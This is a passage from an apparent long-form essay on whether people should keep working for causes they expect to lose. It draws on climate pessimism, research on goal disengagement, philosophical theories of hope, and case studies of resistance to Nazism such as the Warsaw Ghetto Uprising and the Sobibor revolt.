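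Mann has written that doomism is now arguably a greater threat to climate action than outright denial. The worry is that forecasts of failure help to cause it. Suppose 1,000 campaigners together have a 30% chance of success, and a famous writer convinces 900 of them that the chance is only 2%. Those 900 leave, and the remaining 100 do have only a 2% chance. If the campaign then fails, people will think the writer was right, even though the forecast was wrong when it was made.

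This can happen only if readers respond by doing less, which Franzen at least doesn't tell them to do. It also doesn't show the pessimists are wrong, and someone who believes the chance is 2% shouldn't have to say otherwise. But it is a good reason to be careful before announcing that a shared effort is doomed.

A stronger criticism is that the pessimists are too certain. Franzen wrote that he could run ten thousand scenarios through his head without finding one that met the two-degree target. As Higgins points out, nobody can imagine that many different scenarios, and Franzen seems to know the results in advance. His forecast rests mainly on the view that people, by nature, won't accept sacrifices for distant strangers and future generations. George Marshall also thinks human brains are badly suited to noticing climate change, but he adds that people have an immense capacity for altruism.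 Anyone who isn't sure which tendency will be stronger should also be unsure how much good campaigning does, and the campaigner's example shows how easily such doubts can change the answer.

Critics also say that giving up on stopping climate change is easy for people rich enough to avoid the worst of it. A calculation that counts everybody would prevent some of this, because a wealthy campaigner would have to include what failure would mean for people in poorer countries. The activist Andreas Malm answers the pessimists differently, with a comparison to resistance against the Nazis.

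### Letting go of a goal

Psychologists have studied what happens to people who give up. They use the term "goal disengagement" for withdrawing both effort and commitment from a goal one can't reach. *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003) introduced a ten-item questionnaire that many later studies use. It measures how people say they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. Four items are about letting go, such as how easy people find it to reduce their effort, and the other six are about taking up new goals.

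Among 115 American students, those who let go of goals more easily reported less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems. Those who readily took up new goals also reported a stronger sense of purpose. Students who found both difficult reported the most stress.

A second study compared younger and older adults in Montreal. Among the older group, aged 55 to 89, well-being was particularly low in people who let go of goals easily but struggled to find new ones. Wrosch and colleagues suggest that such people might do better to keep an unattainable goal than to have nothing to pursue. Among younger adults, new goals were linked to well-being mainly in people who had trouble letting go of old ones. The study had only 120 participants, and among older people who let go easily, the link between new goals and well-being was only marginally significant.

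Larger reviews also find that psychological health is more strongly linked to taking up new goals than to letting go of old ones. Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2017), in *Goal adjustment capacities and health*, combined 33 samples and found effect sizes of 0.17 for taking up new goals and 0.07 for letting go. Among people at risk of depression, letting go was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms, while taking up new goals was associated with fewer.

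*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) covers 235 studies. The table gives the average correlations. Well-being includes life satisfaction and a sense of purpose, and distress includes stress, anxiety and depression.

| | Well-being | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.025 | −0.118 |
| Taking up new goals | 0.255 | −0.206 |
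| Being generally flexible about goals | 0.326 | −0.266 |

People who let go more easily are a little less distressed, but the review found no clear link between letting go and well-being. The effects are modest. Letting go accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in distress, and taking up new goals accounts for about 6.5% of the variation in well-being. Riddell and colleagues rated the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because most studies measured everything at one time and journals may have published mainly the positive results.

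Riddell and colleagues also found that optimistic people and those with more positive emotions were more likely to take up new goals, so happiness may be partly a cause of moving on and not only a result. The evidence on letting go is also mixed. In *Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients*, disrupted goals reduced quality of life about half as much in patients who let go easily as in those who didn't. But in the 2025 review, people who let go more easily had more physical and social problems, a category that includes burnout. The longitudinal and experimental studies did not show this link, and the problems may have led people to let go. *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013) also pointed out that most research had measured people's general ability to let go, which may not show how they would cope with giving up one particular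 goal.

Someone thinking of leaving a cause may find it easier if they look for another goal first. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of the research, describes an experiment with anagrams that had no solution. Optimistic people who felt in control of their lives gave up sooner if they had another task to turn to. So hopeful people don't necessarily persist longest. Committed activists may find leaving especially hard, though, because people have more trouble letting go of goals that they chose for themselves and that fit their values.

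Nearly all this research is about private goals, such as having a career, saving a marriage or staying healthy. Giving up on a marriage that is already over mostly affects the person's own life, but leaving a shared cause makes success less likely for everyone still in it. A member of a resistance group who quits may well sleep better, for example, but the families in hiding will have one fewer person to bring them food. The questionnaire is also about goals that people have to stop pursuing, so it can't be used to judge whether someone has reached that point.

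## Whether continued effort needs hope

Many people assume that someone who decides a cause is still worth their time needs hope to keep working on it, perhaps for years. They think anyone who expects to lose must eventually give up or deceive themselves about the odds. Whether they are right depends partly on what hope is.

### Hope without optimism

On the standard philosophical account, hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) explains that nearly every version of this account sets no minimum probability, so people can hope for things they consider extremely unlikely. Someone with a disease that kills 98% of patients can hope to recover while expecting to die. Optimists also think the outcome they hope for is more likely than not, or at least more likely than other people think based on the evidence.

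If hoping for an outcome only requires wanting it and believing it possible, people can hope against long odds without deceiving themselves. A resistance member who wants the occupiers gone and gives her side a 2% chance of success already hopes.

Most philosophers who work on hope now think that the standard account, which treats hope as a desire plus an estimate of the odds, leaves something out. Chignell (2022), in *The Focus Theory of Hope*, discusses a well-known counterexample from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Andy and Red share a prison cell. They want to escape equally badly and both think escape is unlikely but possible, yet Andy hopes while Red despairs. If two people can differ in this way, hope must involve something more, and that extra ingredient may be what keeps Andy going.

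Philip Pettit thinks the extra ingredient in hope is a way of acting. People who take precautions act as if a feared event will happen, even if they think it probably won't. Similarly, he thinks people with substantial hope act as if what they want has a good chance of happening. This would keep them from losing heart at each piece of bad news. It could also be dangerous, since a fighter who acts as if an ambush will probably succeed may not plan an escape route.

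Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves this way. They take the chances as they are and consider them good enough to try. Her example is two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of a drug they know has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Both badly want to live. Bess's hope of being the one in a hundred keeps her going, while Alan dwells on how slim the chance is. Martin argues that a hopeful person treats the probability as high enough to permit planning and daydreaming about success, and treats the attraction of success as a reason to do these things. This account fits Bess well, but it fits less well with people who hope against their better judgement, such as someone who still hopes that a cruel former partner will call.

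Chignell himself proposes that hope and despair differ in what people focus on when they think about the outcome. Hopeful people tend to focus on its possibility, without being overwhelmed by the reasons to expect failure, while despairing people focus on how improbable it is. One advantage of this view is that people have some control over their attention, but little over their desires or the evidence, so Red could become more hopeful without revising his estimate of the odds.

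That would answer the charge of self-deception if attention didn't affect belief. But someone who spends every day thinking about how a plan could work may stop noticing the ways it could fail. Still, none of these accounts requires people to overestimate their chances, so hope is at least compatible with accurate pessimism.

### Being slow to conclude that one will fail

Anyone working towards a difficult goal will get plenty of evidence that it is going badly. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that people often quit because of this evidence, not because they lack willpower. A doctoral student whose papers keep getting rejected may have no trouble sitting down to write but come to doubt that more effort will get her anywhere. Under ordinary decision theory, she should switch as soon as another option has a higher expected value. Morton and Paul point out that someone who always did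 this would need a lot of luck to finish anything difficult, because most long projects look hopeless at times.

One way to avoid this is to refuse to reconsider, but then people would miss good reasons to quit. The philosopher Berislav Marušić offers another way. He holds that people who sincerely resolve to do something that is up to them should believe they will do it, whatever the odds. Morton and Paul reply that people with difficult goals usually don't know whether success is up to them. The student, for example, can't tell in advance whether continued effort will be enough to get a doctorate.

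Morton and Paul's own solution concerns how strong evidence must be before a person changes her mind, which they call her evidential threshold. Evidence about a distant goal is usually inconclusive, so two reasonable people can disagree about what it supports. Some thresholds are unreasonable because they would lead to too many false beliefs. Morton and Paul think people may use whichever of the remaining thresholds best serves their goals. Someone committed to a goal has a practical reason to use a high threshold, because even a temporary loss of confidence could make her quit. An observer has no such reason, so the student may reasonably go on believing she will succeed after a fair-minded observer has concluded that she won't.

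For example, a student choosing between English, physics and political science can reasonably rule out English after one disastrous essay. Once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam should not be enough to make her leave. She shouldn't ignore the exam, which may show that she needs to study differently. If bad results keep coming, at some point she should become much less confident.

Waiting longer before quitting saves more promising projects but also prolongs work on doomed ones. Suppose that a promising project has a 60% chance of a setback in any given year, and a doomed one has a 90% chance. Someone who quits if the first two years both go badly will abandon 36% of promising projects. Someone who quits only if the first five years all go badly will abandon 8% of them, but will spend at least five years on every doomed project. Quitting after two bad years would end 81% of those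 doomed projects at that point.

People who think in precise probabilities may object that this is a reason to delay quitting, not to change one's beliefs. If promising and doomed projects are equally common, two bad years leave a 31% chance that a project is promising, no matter who is judging. The student could accept that figure and stay anyway because the goal is worth it. Morton and Paul prefer plain beliefs to probabilities and doubt that evidence always supports exactly one conclusion. The objection is strong when people know the relevant figures, but someone trying to liberate a country rarely knows them.

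*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) argues that the account disregards the importance of freedom. One problem it raises is how a person's reasoning before committing to a goal fits with her reasoning afterwards. If one bad essay is enough for a student to rule out studying English, it is odd that merely choosing English should make the next bad essay count for less.

Morton and Paul set limits that keep patience from becoming delusion. Committing to a goal raises the threshold for changing one's mind only in response to new evidence, so it can't justify optimism about a goal that was already hopeless. If an adult has often tried to run a mile in under ten minutes and never succeeded, resolving to have a world-class running career doesn't make it reasonable to expect one. Strong enough evidence should also change anyone's mind, even if they would work better without knowing about that evidence.

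The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A student from a poor family who refuses to drop a class and then fails it may lose her funding and have to leave college. Morton and Paul suggest that she may do better to stay very sensitive to bad news. By the same reasoning, a resistance cell should react quickly to signs that the police have found it, because it is unlikely to get a second chance.

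People in a shared cause have another reason for caution, because if they all require stronger evidence before doubting a strategy, nobody in the group will be quick to notice that it has stopped working. They could compensate by regularly asking a sympathetic outsider to assess the evidence.

All this helps people who are still unsure how things will turn out. It helps less if they already have good evidence that they will probably fail, since a high threshold only delays that conclusion. Morton and Paul allow a person to commit to a goal with quite low expectations, as long as she thinks success is possible. But they don't want her to keep "two sets of books", with an accurate belief about her chances and a separate, more hopeful attitude that guides her actions. They compare this to believing a ladder is unsafe but climbing it as if it were sound.

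The comparison works for a student who could become a lawyer instead, but less well for someone on the roof of a burning house, who may have to use the ladder anyway. Morton and Paul say the best cases for hope are those with no good alternative, such as serious illness or an unjust prison sentence. A threat to humanity's survival is similar in that humanity has no substitute. But a person can still switch to another cause, so humanity's lack of a substitute does not automatically justify working on this one.

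*Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) defends a larger role for hope. It argues that hopeful people who persevere give extra weight to how well things might go, and less to the safer option that would probably go fairly well. This explains how someone can persevere without overestimating their chances, but it also makes perseverance a kind of gamble.

### Despair about making no difference

Some people despair because they think their own actions change nothing, even if the cause has a fair chance of succeeding. In *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making* (2022), Chignell discusses consumers who believe it is wrong to buy certain products but are so demoralised by how little their private choices seem to achieve that they can't resist buying them.

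Chignell finds a response in Immanuel Kant, who is better known for saying that people should do their duty whatever the results. Kant thought that morality also gives people a goal, a world in which everyone is virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be. People who believed this goal was impossible to reach would lose heart and might stop trying to be good. Chignell's *Demoralization and Hope* (2023) argues that the most promising version of Kant's case for religious belief starts from this danger. On this version, because people need to keep hoping, they may be morally justified in believing in whatever would make the goal possible, including God, even without enough evidence.

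A secular version might let the consumer believe that her choices matter if she would otherwise give up. Anyone who thinks beliefs should follow the evidence will find this hard to accept. Morton and Paul reject usefulness as a direct reason for belief, and allow it to affect only how much evidence people require. Believing for this reason is also risky in practice, because a campaigner who keeps up her morale by believing that her leaflets matter has no reason to find out whether they do.

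Many people who despair in this way don't need special permission, because they have mistaken a very small difference, like that of a single vote, for none. Others are right that their actions do nothing, and they would do better to look for something useful to do than for a comforting belief. A third group makes a real difference but can't see it or feel motivated by it. The remedy for them may be Chignell's kind of focus, which means paying more attention to the possibility that their work will matter without judging it more likely.

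Kant seems to have become gloomier with age. Chignell describes Kant's later position, especially in the 1794 essay "The End of All Things", as at best a "hopeful pessimism". The phrase would suit many people who now work on threats to humanity.

### Radical hope and the Crow

People normally hope for something in particular, so it is unclear what they could hope for if everything they valued were about to disappear. Jonathan Lear discusses this problem in *Radical Hope* (2006), a study of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, a Native American people of the northern Great Plains.

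Crow life had centred on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. A warrior could win honour by planting a decorated stick in the ground in battle and refusing to retreat past it. In the 1880s, after the buffalo had gone, the Crow settled on a reservation, and the United States government no longer allowed tribes to fight each other. Plenty Coups later said of this time, "After this nothing happened." Lear takes the remark seriously. A Crow man could still push a stick into the ground, but this no longer counted as courage, because there was no battle to stand firm in. The Crow had lost the way of life that made such acts possible, and with it their idea of what it meant to live well.

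As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and spotted cattle took their place. In the dream, a storm then blew down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived. The chickadee is a bird that listens to others and learns from them. The tribe's elders concluded that white people would take over the country, and that the Crow could survive if they learned as the chickadee did. Plenty Coups followed this advice by siding with the United States against the Crow's traditional enemies and by urging young people to get an education.

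Plenty Coups trusted that something good would emerge for the Crow. Lear calls this radical hope because the Crow did not yet have the concepts to understand what that good would be. It differed from optimism because Plenty Coups accepted that the old life was over, and from passive waiting because it gave him a reason to negotiate and learn.

The Crow lost most of their territory but survived as a people and kept a reservation in Montana. That doesn't prove that radical hope saved them, since an alliance with the stronger side might have produced the same result without it. Plenty Coups also trusted his dream as a message from the spirits. People without that confidence need another reason to think anything good will follow, and the mere possibility that it will is a much weaker reason.

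Thaler (2023), in *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, uses the idea of radical hope to reinterpret climate pessimists such as Scranton and the members of the Dark Mountain Project. Critics accuse these writers of defeatism, but Thaler replies that they reject a particular kind of hope, the belief that new technology or ordinary politics will solve the problem. He calls this belief "cruel optimism", a term from the theorist Lauren Berlant, because he thinks it helps sustain the system causing the damage. In his view, these writers still hope that something better will follow, but they refuse to describe it because any description would resemble the present too closely.

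This is a generous reading, and Thaler acknowledges that it conflicts with some of what these writers say. It helps to explain why Scranton, after calling civilisation dead, still wants people to preserve their culture for whoever comes next. But it attributes hope to people who often deny having it, and almost any pessimist who publishes a book could count as hopeful by this standard. Thaler also concedes that these writers are wrong to dismiss every form of activism, and that they sometimes confuse the end of a civilisation with the end of the species.

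That distinction limits where radical hope applies. The survivors of a fallen society may come to value things their ancestors couldn't have imagined, but people facing extinction can't hope for a good life after it.

### What the experiments measure

Psychologists have tested whether hope makes people act, but they often mean something different by "hope" than philosophers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Snyder's theory, the most influential in psychology, defines hope as a sense of successful determination and a belief that one has workable routes to one's goals. Someone who scores highly on Snyder's measure is close to what philosophers would call an optimist. Studies that find benefits from this kind of hope therefore provide little evidence about people who want something badly and expect to fail.

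Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt (2016), in *Giving hope a sporting chance*, found that hope is distinct from optimism when an outcome is possible but not probable, as it is for anyone facing long odds. So people seem able to hope in the philosophers' sense in practice.

Whether such hope leads to action is harder to establish. Research on protest usually measures group efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve its aims by acting together. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 182 effects from earlier research on collective action, which covered intentions to act as well as actual behaviour. Collective action had an average correlation of 0.34 with group efficacy, 0.35 with a sense of injustice and 0.38 with identifying with the group. Belief in success was therefore linked to collective action, but no more strongly than the other two motives, which can remain when people lose confidence.

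Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren (2018) found that group efficacy predicted collective action only when hope was high. This makes sense if hope means thinking that change is possible. A union may be good at organising strikes, but its members have little reason to strike if they think nothing could make the employer give way. On this evidence, people need to think success is possible, which is a much weaker requirement than thinking it likely. Even this requirement may not apply to people with nothing left to lose. The sociologist Rachel Einwohner found that fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto revolted after they had given up hope of surviving.

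In the largest experiment on the effects of gloomy messages, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One described the damage in bleak terms to provoke negative emotions. It raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The researchers also gave participants a tedious number-checking task and had trees planted in return for completed work. None of the interventions increased this effort, and several reduced it, including the gloomy one.

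Some of the more cheerful interventions also reduced tree planting, so gloom may not have been the cause, and campaigners would be going a little too far if they concluded that doom makes people talk more and do less. The doom message was also about how bad climate change is, not how likely people are to stop it, and someone can be terrified of a danger and still think it quite preventable. A few minutes of checking numbers may not predict whether a person will spend ten years in a campaign, where friends, habits and a salary also help to keep people going.

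### People who expect to lose

First-person accounts are more informative about long commitments, but they can't establish how common these commitments are. People who lost hope and quit have less reason to write such accounts, and those who do write may misjudge what motivates them.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is an essay by a new parent who thinks artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone. It compares the situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that the illness affects everybody. The writer refuses to take comfort from false beliefs or from avoiding the subject. The essay recommends accepting the fear and grief, which most people can tolerate, while still enjoying meals, music and time with one's child. It compares giving up these pleasures to burning one's last thousand dollars because a fire has destroyed the rest of a million.

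The writer keeps working, and calls this "creating space for miracles". The work probably won't help, but it might make people better able to use unexpected good luck. The writer suggests that the chance of things going well is perhaps 3% or 5%, and says that a good person wouldn't retire to the countryside on those odds. The writer also warns that certainty can be tempting, because someone who already expects the worst has less to fear from bad news.

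This writer rejects "finding hope because there's a chance", but would count as hopeful on the standard account, since the essay describes an outcome the writer wants and thinks possible. The writer has given up optimism and no longer takes comfort in a small chance. It is harder to say whether the writer counts as hopeful on Martin's account, because the writer treats the chance as good enough to justify working, but not as a reason to feel better.

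In *Little Echo* (2025), the blogger Zvi describes a winter gathering in Berkeley on the theme "I don't think we're going to make it". He agrees, and thinks humanity will lose by default. He could spend his days with his family and friends, but he returns to his computer almost every day because he thinks anything else would soon stop satisfying him. He seems to be motivated more by loyalty, or by being unable to live with himself if he stopped, than by the results he expects.

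During the singing, though, he kept hearing an old slogan in his head: "I believe that we will win." It came from an advertisement for the United States men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team didn't win. Zvi doesn't treat the slogan as evidence, and says that he acts on his real view of the odds. This closely resembles the two sets of books that Morton and Paul warn against, but they were worried about people basing their decisions on the hopeful set. Zvi bases his plans on the pessimistic set and keeps the hopeful one only for comfort.

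## What resistance to fascism achieved

Zvi and others who work while expecting to lose can't yet know what their work will achieve, but historians know what happened to many of the people who resisted fascism in the 1940s. Fascism is dictatorial nationalism that promises to restore a supposedly humiliated nation through a single party, obedience to a leader, and violence. It took its name from Benito Mussolini's movement in Italy. Most historians count Nazism as a version of fascism that added a programme of racial conquest and murder.

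### Britain in May 1940

By late May 1940, the German army had trapped most of Britain's field army near Dunkirk, and France was close to defeat. From 26 to 28 May, the five members of the British War Cabinet argued about whether to ask Italy, which was still neutral, to help find out what peace terms Hitler would accept. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to ask because he saw no harm in finding out, though he would have accepted only terms that left Britain independent. Winston Churchill, who had been prime minister for just over two weeks, disagreed.

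According to the minutes, Churchill said that Britain would get no worse terms if it fought on and lost than if it settled immediately, and that the odds against decent terms at that moment were a thousand to one. He didn't argue that Britain would win. If he was right about the terms, fighting on was the better choice even at poor odds, because settling early would gain very little. The weakness of this argument is that a longer war kills more people, whatever the final terms. The war killed about 450,000 British soldiers and civilians.

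The military chiefs thought Britain could hold out if its air force survived, but saw no chance of long-term success without full economic support from the United States. On 28 May, Churchill won the backing of his wider group of ministers, and the proposal to approach Italy lapsed. The odds then improved quickly. Naval planners had hoped to rescue about 45,000 men from Dunkirk, but by 4 June ships had brought back about 338,000 Allied soldiers. Germany never invaded Britain, and within eighteen months the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany.

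The War Cabinet's minutes, which the government kept secret for about thirty years, record three days of argument about whether to fight on. Churchill wrongly claimed in his memoirs that the question was never on the agenda.

### Refusal in Norway and rescue in Denmark

In February 1942, Vidkun Quisling, who led Norway's collaborationist government, ordered the country's teachers to join a new union under his party's control and announced a compulsory youth movement like the Hitler Youth. Underground organisers circulated a short statement of refusal for teachers to copy, sign and post individually. Most of the country's roughly 12,000 teachers did so. The police arrested about 1,100 of them and shipped more than 500 to the Arctic port of Kirkenes, where they did forced labour for the German army. The other teachers still refused. The government had released the prisoners by November, and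 it never established a fascist school system.

The teachers wanted to keep Quisling's party out of the classroom, and their chances were fairly good because the government couldn't run schools without them. They could resist without believing that they could drive out the Germans, who occupied Norway until 1945.

The rescue of the Danish Jews also had a narrow aim. In late September 1943, Georg Duckwitz, a German official in Copenhagen, leaked the date of a planned round-up. Danes hid their Jewish neighbours, and over the next few weeks fishing boats took about 7,200 Jews to neutral Sweden. The Germans deported about 470 others to the Theresienstadt ghetto, where most of them survived. The rescuers risked prison, and some refugees drowned. But the rescuers had advantages that Jews in Poland lacked. They had advance warning and a short crossing to a country that had offered to take everyone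 in, and many German troops in Denmark made little effort to stop them.

The Germans never made Danish Jews wear a yellow star, and the popular story that King Christian X wore one in solidarity with them is false.

### Two attempts inside Germany

The White Rose, a small group of Munich students and one professor, wrote six leaflets against the Nazi regime between June 1942 and February 1943. In one, they reported that Germans had murdered 300,000 Jews in Poland. They wanted to clear their consciences, but they also hoped for results. In the later leaflets, they argued that Hitler could no longer win the war and called on Germans to resist. On 18 February 1943, a caretaker caught Hans and Sophie Scholl distributing the sixth leaflet at their university, and four days later the state beheaded them and their friend Christoph Probst. Sophie's cellmate later recalled her predicting that the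 students would revolt, but they did not. Allied aircraft dropped copies of the leaflet over Germany that summer, with no visible effect on the war.

The officers and officials who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 had a much better chance of changing events. Claus von Stauffenberg carried a bomb into a meeting at Hitler's headquarters, but had time to arm only one of his two charges. The second would probably have killed Hitler. He survived, four other people died, and the attempted coup in Berlin collapsed that night. The regime executed about 200 people in connection with the plot and arrested thousands, including the plotters' relatives.

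About half of Germany's military deaths in the war came after the attempt to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, so even a modest chance of ending the war early was worth a great deal. But killing him might not have ended it, since the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender and many of the plotters hoped for better terms.

Henning von Tresckow, one of the leading plotters, is famous for saying that practical success no longer mattered, only that the German resistance had dared to act before the world and history. The words come from a fellow conspirator's memoir published after the war, so they may not be exact. Many of the plotters were conservative nationalists who had served the regime for years, and a few had taken part in its crimes, though later tributes sometimes present the group as democrats.

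### The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising

The Jews who fought in Warsaw had far worse odds than any of these people. At its height, the ghetto held almost half a million Jews. In the summer of 1942, the Germans deported almost 300,000 of them to the death camp at Treblinka in less than sixty days. Yad Vashem's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* explains that most residents had not believed this could happen in a city like Warsaw. During the deportations, members of Jewish youth movements founded the Jewish Fighting Organisation (ŻOB in Polish). Its first weapons were five pistols and eight hand grenades, all of which the Germans seized on 3 September.

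On 18 January 1943, German troops entered the Warsaw Ghetto, probably to deport about 8,000 people, but the residents thought they had come for everyone. Some fighters fired pistols they had hidden, many other people hid, and the Germans left after four days with about 5,000 people. The historian Samuel Kassow, whose lecture is described in USC Shoah Foundation's *What was unique about the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising?*, says the Jews believed they had foiled a plan to wipe out the ghetto. The Home Army, the main Polish underground force, had previously given the fighters only ten pistols, but it was impressed by the resistance and sent more weapons. Residents spent the next three months building bunkers. The January fighting saved perhaps 3,000 people from deportation for only a few months, but it made the larger revolt possible.

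Lehnstaedt (2025) writes in *The Forgotten Resistance* that by April the ŻOB probably had just over 300 fighters, almost all aged 19 to 25. They had two rifles, a few captured machine guns, a few hundred grenades, and several hundred pistols with no more than 10 to 15 shots each. A separate right-wing group, the ŻZW, had about 250 members and better weapons. Lehnstaedt thinks at most 600 people fought, while the historian Yisrael Gutman put the number at about 750.

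On 19 April, the SS came to empty the ghetto. The fighters ambushed two columns from the surrounding buildings and drove them out. The SS suffered twelve casualties that day, and the ŻOB lost one fighter. SS commander Jürgen Stroop took over that morning and soon began burning the ghetto down building by building. By the end of April, the ŻOB could hardly fight any more.

The uprising lasted until 16 May mainly because about 50,000 unarmed residents refused to leave. They hid in more than 600 bunkers, which the Germans had to find and break into one at a time. Only 28 of the almost 4,000 workers in one group of workshops obeyed the order to move to a labour camp. Some of the worst suffering was in the bunkers. One survivor described a baby who began to cry while Germans were digging nearby and was dead by the time the danger had passed.

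At least 7,000 Jews died in the uprising, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*, and the Germans deported almost everyone else to labour camps or to Treblinka. Jürgen Stroop, the German commander, reported 16 dead and 85 wounded on his side, but the Polish Home Army, which had good information from hospitals, estimated 86 dead and 420 wounded. The historian Stephan Lehnstaedt suspects that Stroop left out his non-German auxiliaries.

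Zivia Lubetkin, one of the leaders of the Warsaw ghetto uprising, testified at the 1961 trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann that the fighters knew they would be defeated, but also knew the Germans would suffer heavy losses. When the first Germans were killed, she said, the fighters were so happy that they no longer cared about the next day. Her fellow commander Yitzhak Zuckerman later described the choice as dying at Treblinka or dying in the uprising. These reasons for fighting, honour and revenge, did not depend on winning.

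But not everyone was without hope. Mordechai Anielewicz, who commanded the ŻOB, used to shout that they were all going to die for their honour. Marek Edelman, another commander, met him on 20 April and found him changed. Edelman later thought Anielewicz had secretly believed in some sort of victory all along and had kept "some kind of a childlike hope".

Being certain of death also made the fighters neglect their own survival. They had prepared no bunkers for themselves and no hiding places outside the ghetto, because they didn't think anyone would still be alive to use them. Zuckerman recalled that they saw even thinking about escape as a human weakness. Some of them were still alive in May, and their comrades had to improvise an escape through the sewers. About 70 got out, and fewer than 30 of those survived until liberation. Preparing a few hiding places might have saved more of them without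 weakening the revolt.

Anielewicz's last letter is one of the most quoted documents of the uprising. In the version in Yad Vashem's *Fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto*, he predicts that only a handful of Jews will survive, then says that his life's dream has become a reality. Sosnick (2017), in *Holocaust and Heroism*, thinks Anielewicz probably never wrote the most famous lines. Zuckerman, who received the letter, later said that the original lacked the pathos of the published text. None of the ŻZW members who fought at its main position survived, and the ŻOB's account dominated in Israel after the war. The ŻZW's political heirs responded by creating some myths of their own, including an invented commander called Dawid Apfelbaum.

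### The revolt at Sobibor

The prisoners at Sobibor, a death camp in eastern occupied Poland, planned their revolt as an escape. On 14 October 1943, a group led by Leon Feldhendler and Alexander Pechersky, a captured Soviet officer, lured SS men into workshops one at a time and killed about eleven of them. About 300 of the roughly 600 prisoners then got out through the fences and a minefield. The guards shot those who stayed behind, and search parties caught many of the escapees. About 50 of the escapees survived the war.

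About one prisoner in twelve survived. The SS meant to kill all of them, so their chance of survival without a revolt was close to zero. By the time they revolted, the SS had already murdered at least 167,000 people there.

### Who fought back

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2000) counts armed Jewish resistance in 50 ghettos (five of them major), five major concentration and extermination camps, and 18 forced labour camps. The Germans set up more than a thousand ghettos in Poland and the Soviet Union alone, so most had no armed revolt.

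Einwohner (2022) compares resistance in three ghettos and attributes the differences mainly to whether activists still hoped to survive. In Warsaw, activists concluded that the Germans would kill everyone, and they fought. In Vilna (now Vilnius), activists planned a revolt but couldn't carry it out. Most people there believed the head of their Jewish council, who told them that those who worked would live, according to *Hope and Honor*, Ozacky Stern's (2024) review of Einwohner's book. Many in the underground left for the nearby forests to join partisans. In Łódź, which was more isolated, nobody planned an armed revolt.

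*Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence*, a 2011 study, found a similar pattern when it compared the Warsaw ghetto and the Sobibor death camp with the Łódź ghetto and the Bełżec death camp, where there was no mass resistance. People revolted only where they understood what the Germans were going to do to them. Gutman, quoted by The Jewish Press, also thought that armed resistance won widespread support only when people had given up hope of surviving.

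The loss of hope removed the main reason not to fight, even though hope is supposed to make people act. The Germans punished whole communities for resistance, so a revolt endangered anyone who might have survived by obeying. Suppose a resident thinks that obeying gives her family a 30% chance of survival and that a revolt would cut this to 5%. She has good reason to oppose the revolt. If she learns that obeying gives them no chance, even a 1% chance of escape is an improvement. Those who most wanted to fight were mainly young people without families to care for, which fits this explanation.

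People who kept hoping had some reason to. The Łódź ghetto lasted until August 1944, when Soviet troops had already reached the outskirts of Warsaw, about 120 kilometres away. If the troops had kept advancing, far more people in the ghetto might have survived, and historians might now praise their patience.

Three ghettos are also too few to rule out other explanations. Kassow points out that the head of Warsaw's Jewish council killed himself in July 1942 rather than help with the deportations, so nobody with authority was left to talk people out of fighting. Kassow also thinks Warsaw's Jews were closer to Polish culture, which put a high value on honour.

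Finkel (2015), in *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression*, argues that an underground needs skills as well as the will to fight, and that people learn those skills mainly by surviving earlier, more selective persecution. The Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland from 1939 to 1941 and targeted Zionist activists there. Those who avoided arrest learned how to work in secret before the Germans arrived. In Kraków, which had been under German rule since 1939, the Zionist underground wanted to revolt but was too weak and unskilled. In Białystok, which had been under Soviet rule, experienced Zionists revolted and persuaded the communists to join them.

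Finkel counted organised armed revolts inside ghettos across the region, using 1939 borders. He found fewer than the museum did because his definition is narrower.

| Region | Ghettos | Uprisings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Poland | 317 | 23 | 7.3% |
| Rest of Poland | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Soviet Union | 328 | 3 | 0.9% |

Within Poland, uprisings were also more likely where the Zionist movement had more members before the war. Neither the size of the ghetto nor whether it had a wall or fence made a clear difference. After allowing for these and other factors, Finkel estimates that the odds of an uprising were about 4.4 times as high in eastern Poland as elsewhere in the country. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below 1 (no difference) to almost 21. Finkel had no direct measure of skill, and calls the analysis a strong test of plausibility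 only.

Finkel's explanation is compatible with Einwohner's. He found that nearly all uprisings began when the Germans came, or seemed to have come, to destroy a ghetto for good, when people had least reason to hope. People may have wanted to fight because they had lost hope, and some may have been able to because they had experience. Finkel's *Resistance in the ghettoes* (University of Wisconsin–Madison) says that some Jews in western Poland started organising in 1942, but by then it was too late to learn. So people who fear they may one day have to resist have good reason to practise while the danger still looks remote.

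### How often resistance campaigns succeed

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied more than 300 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Erica Chenoweth*, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

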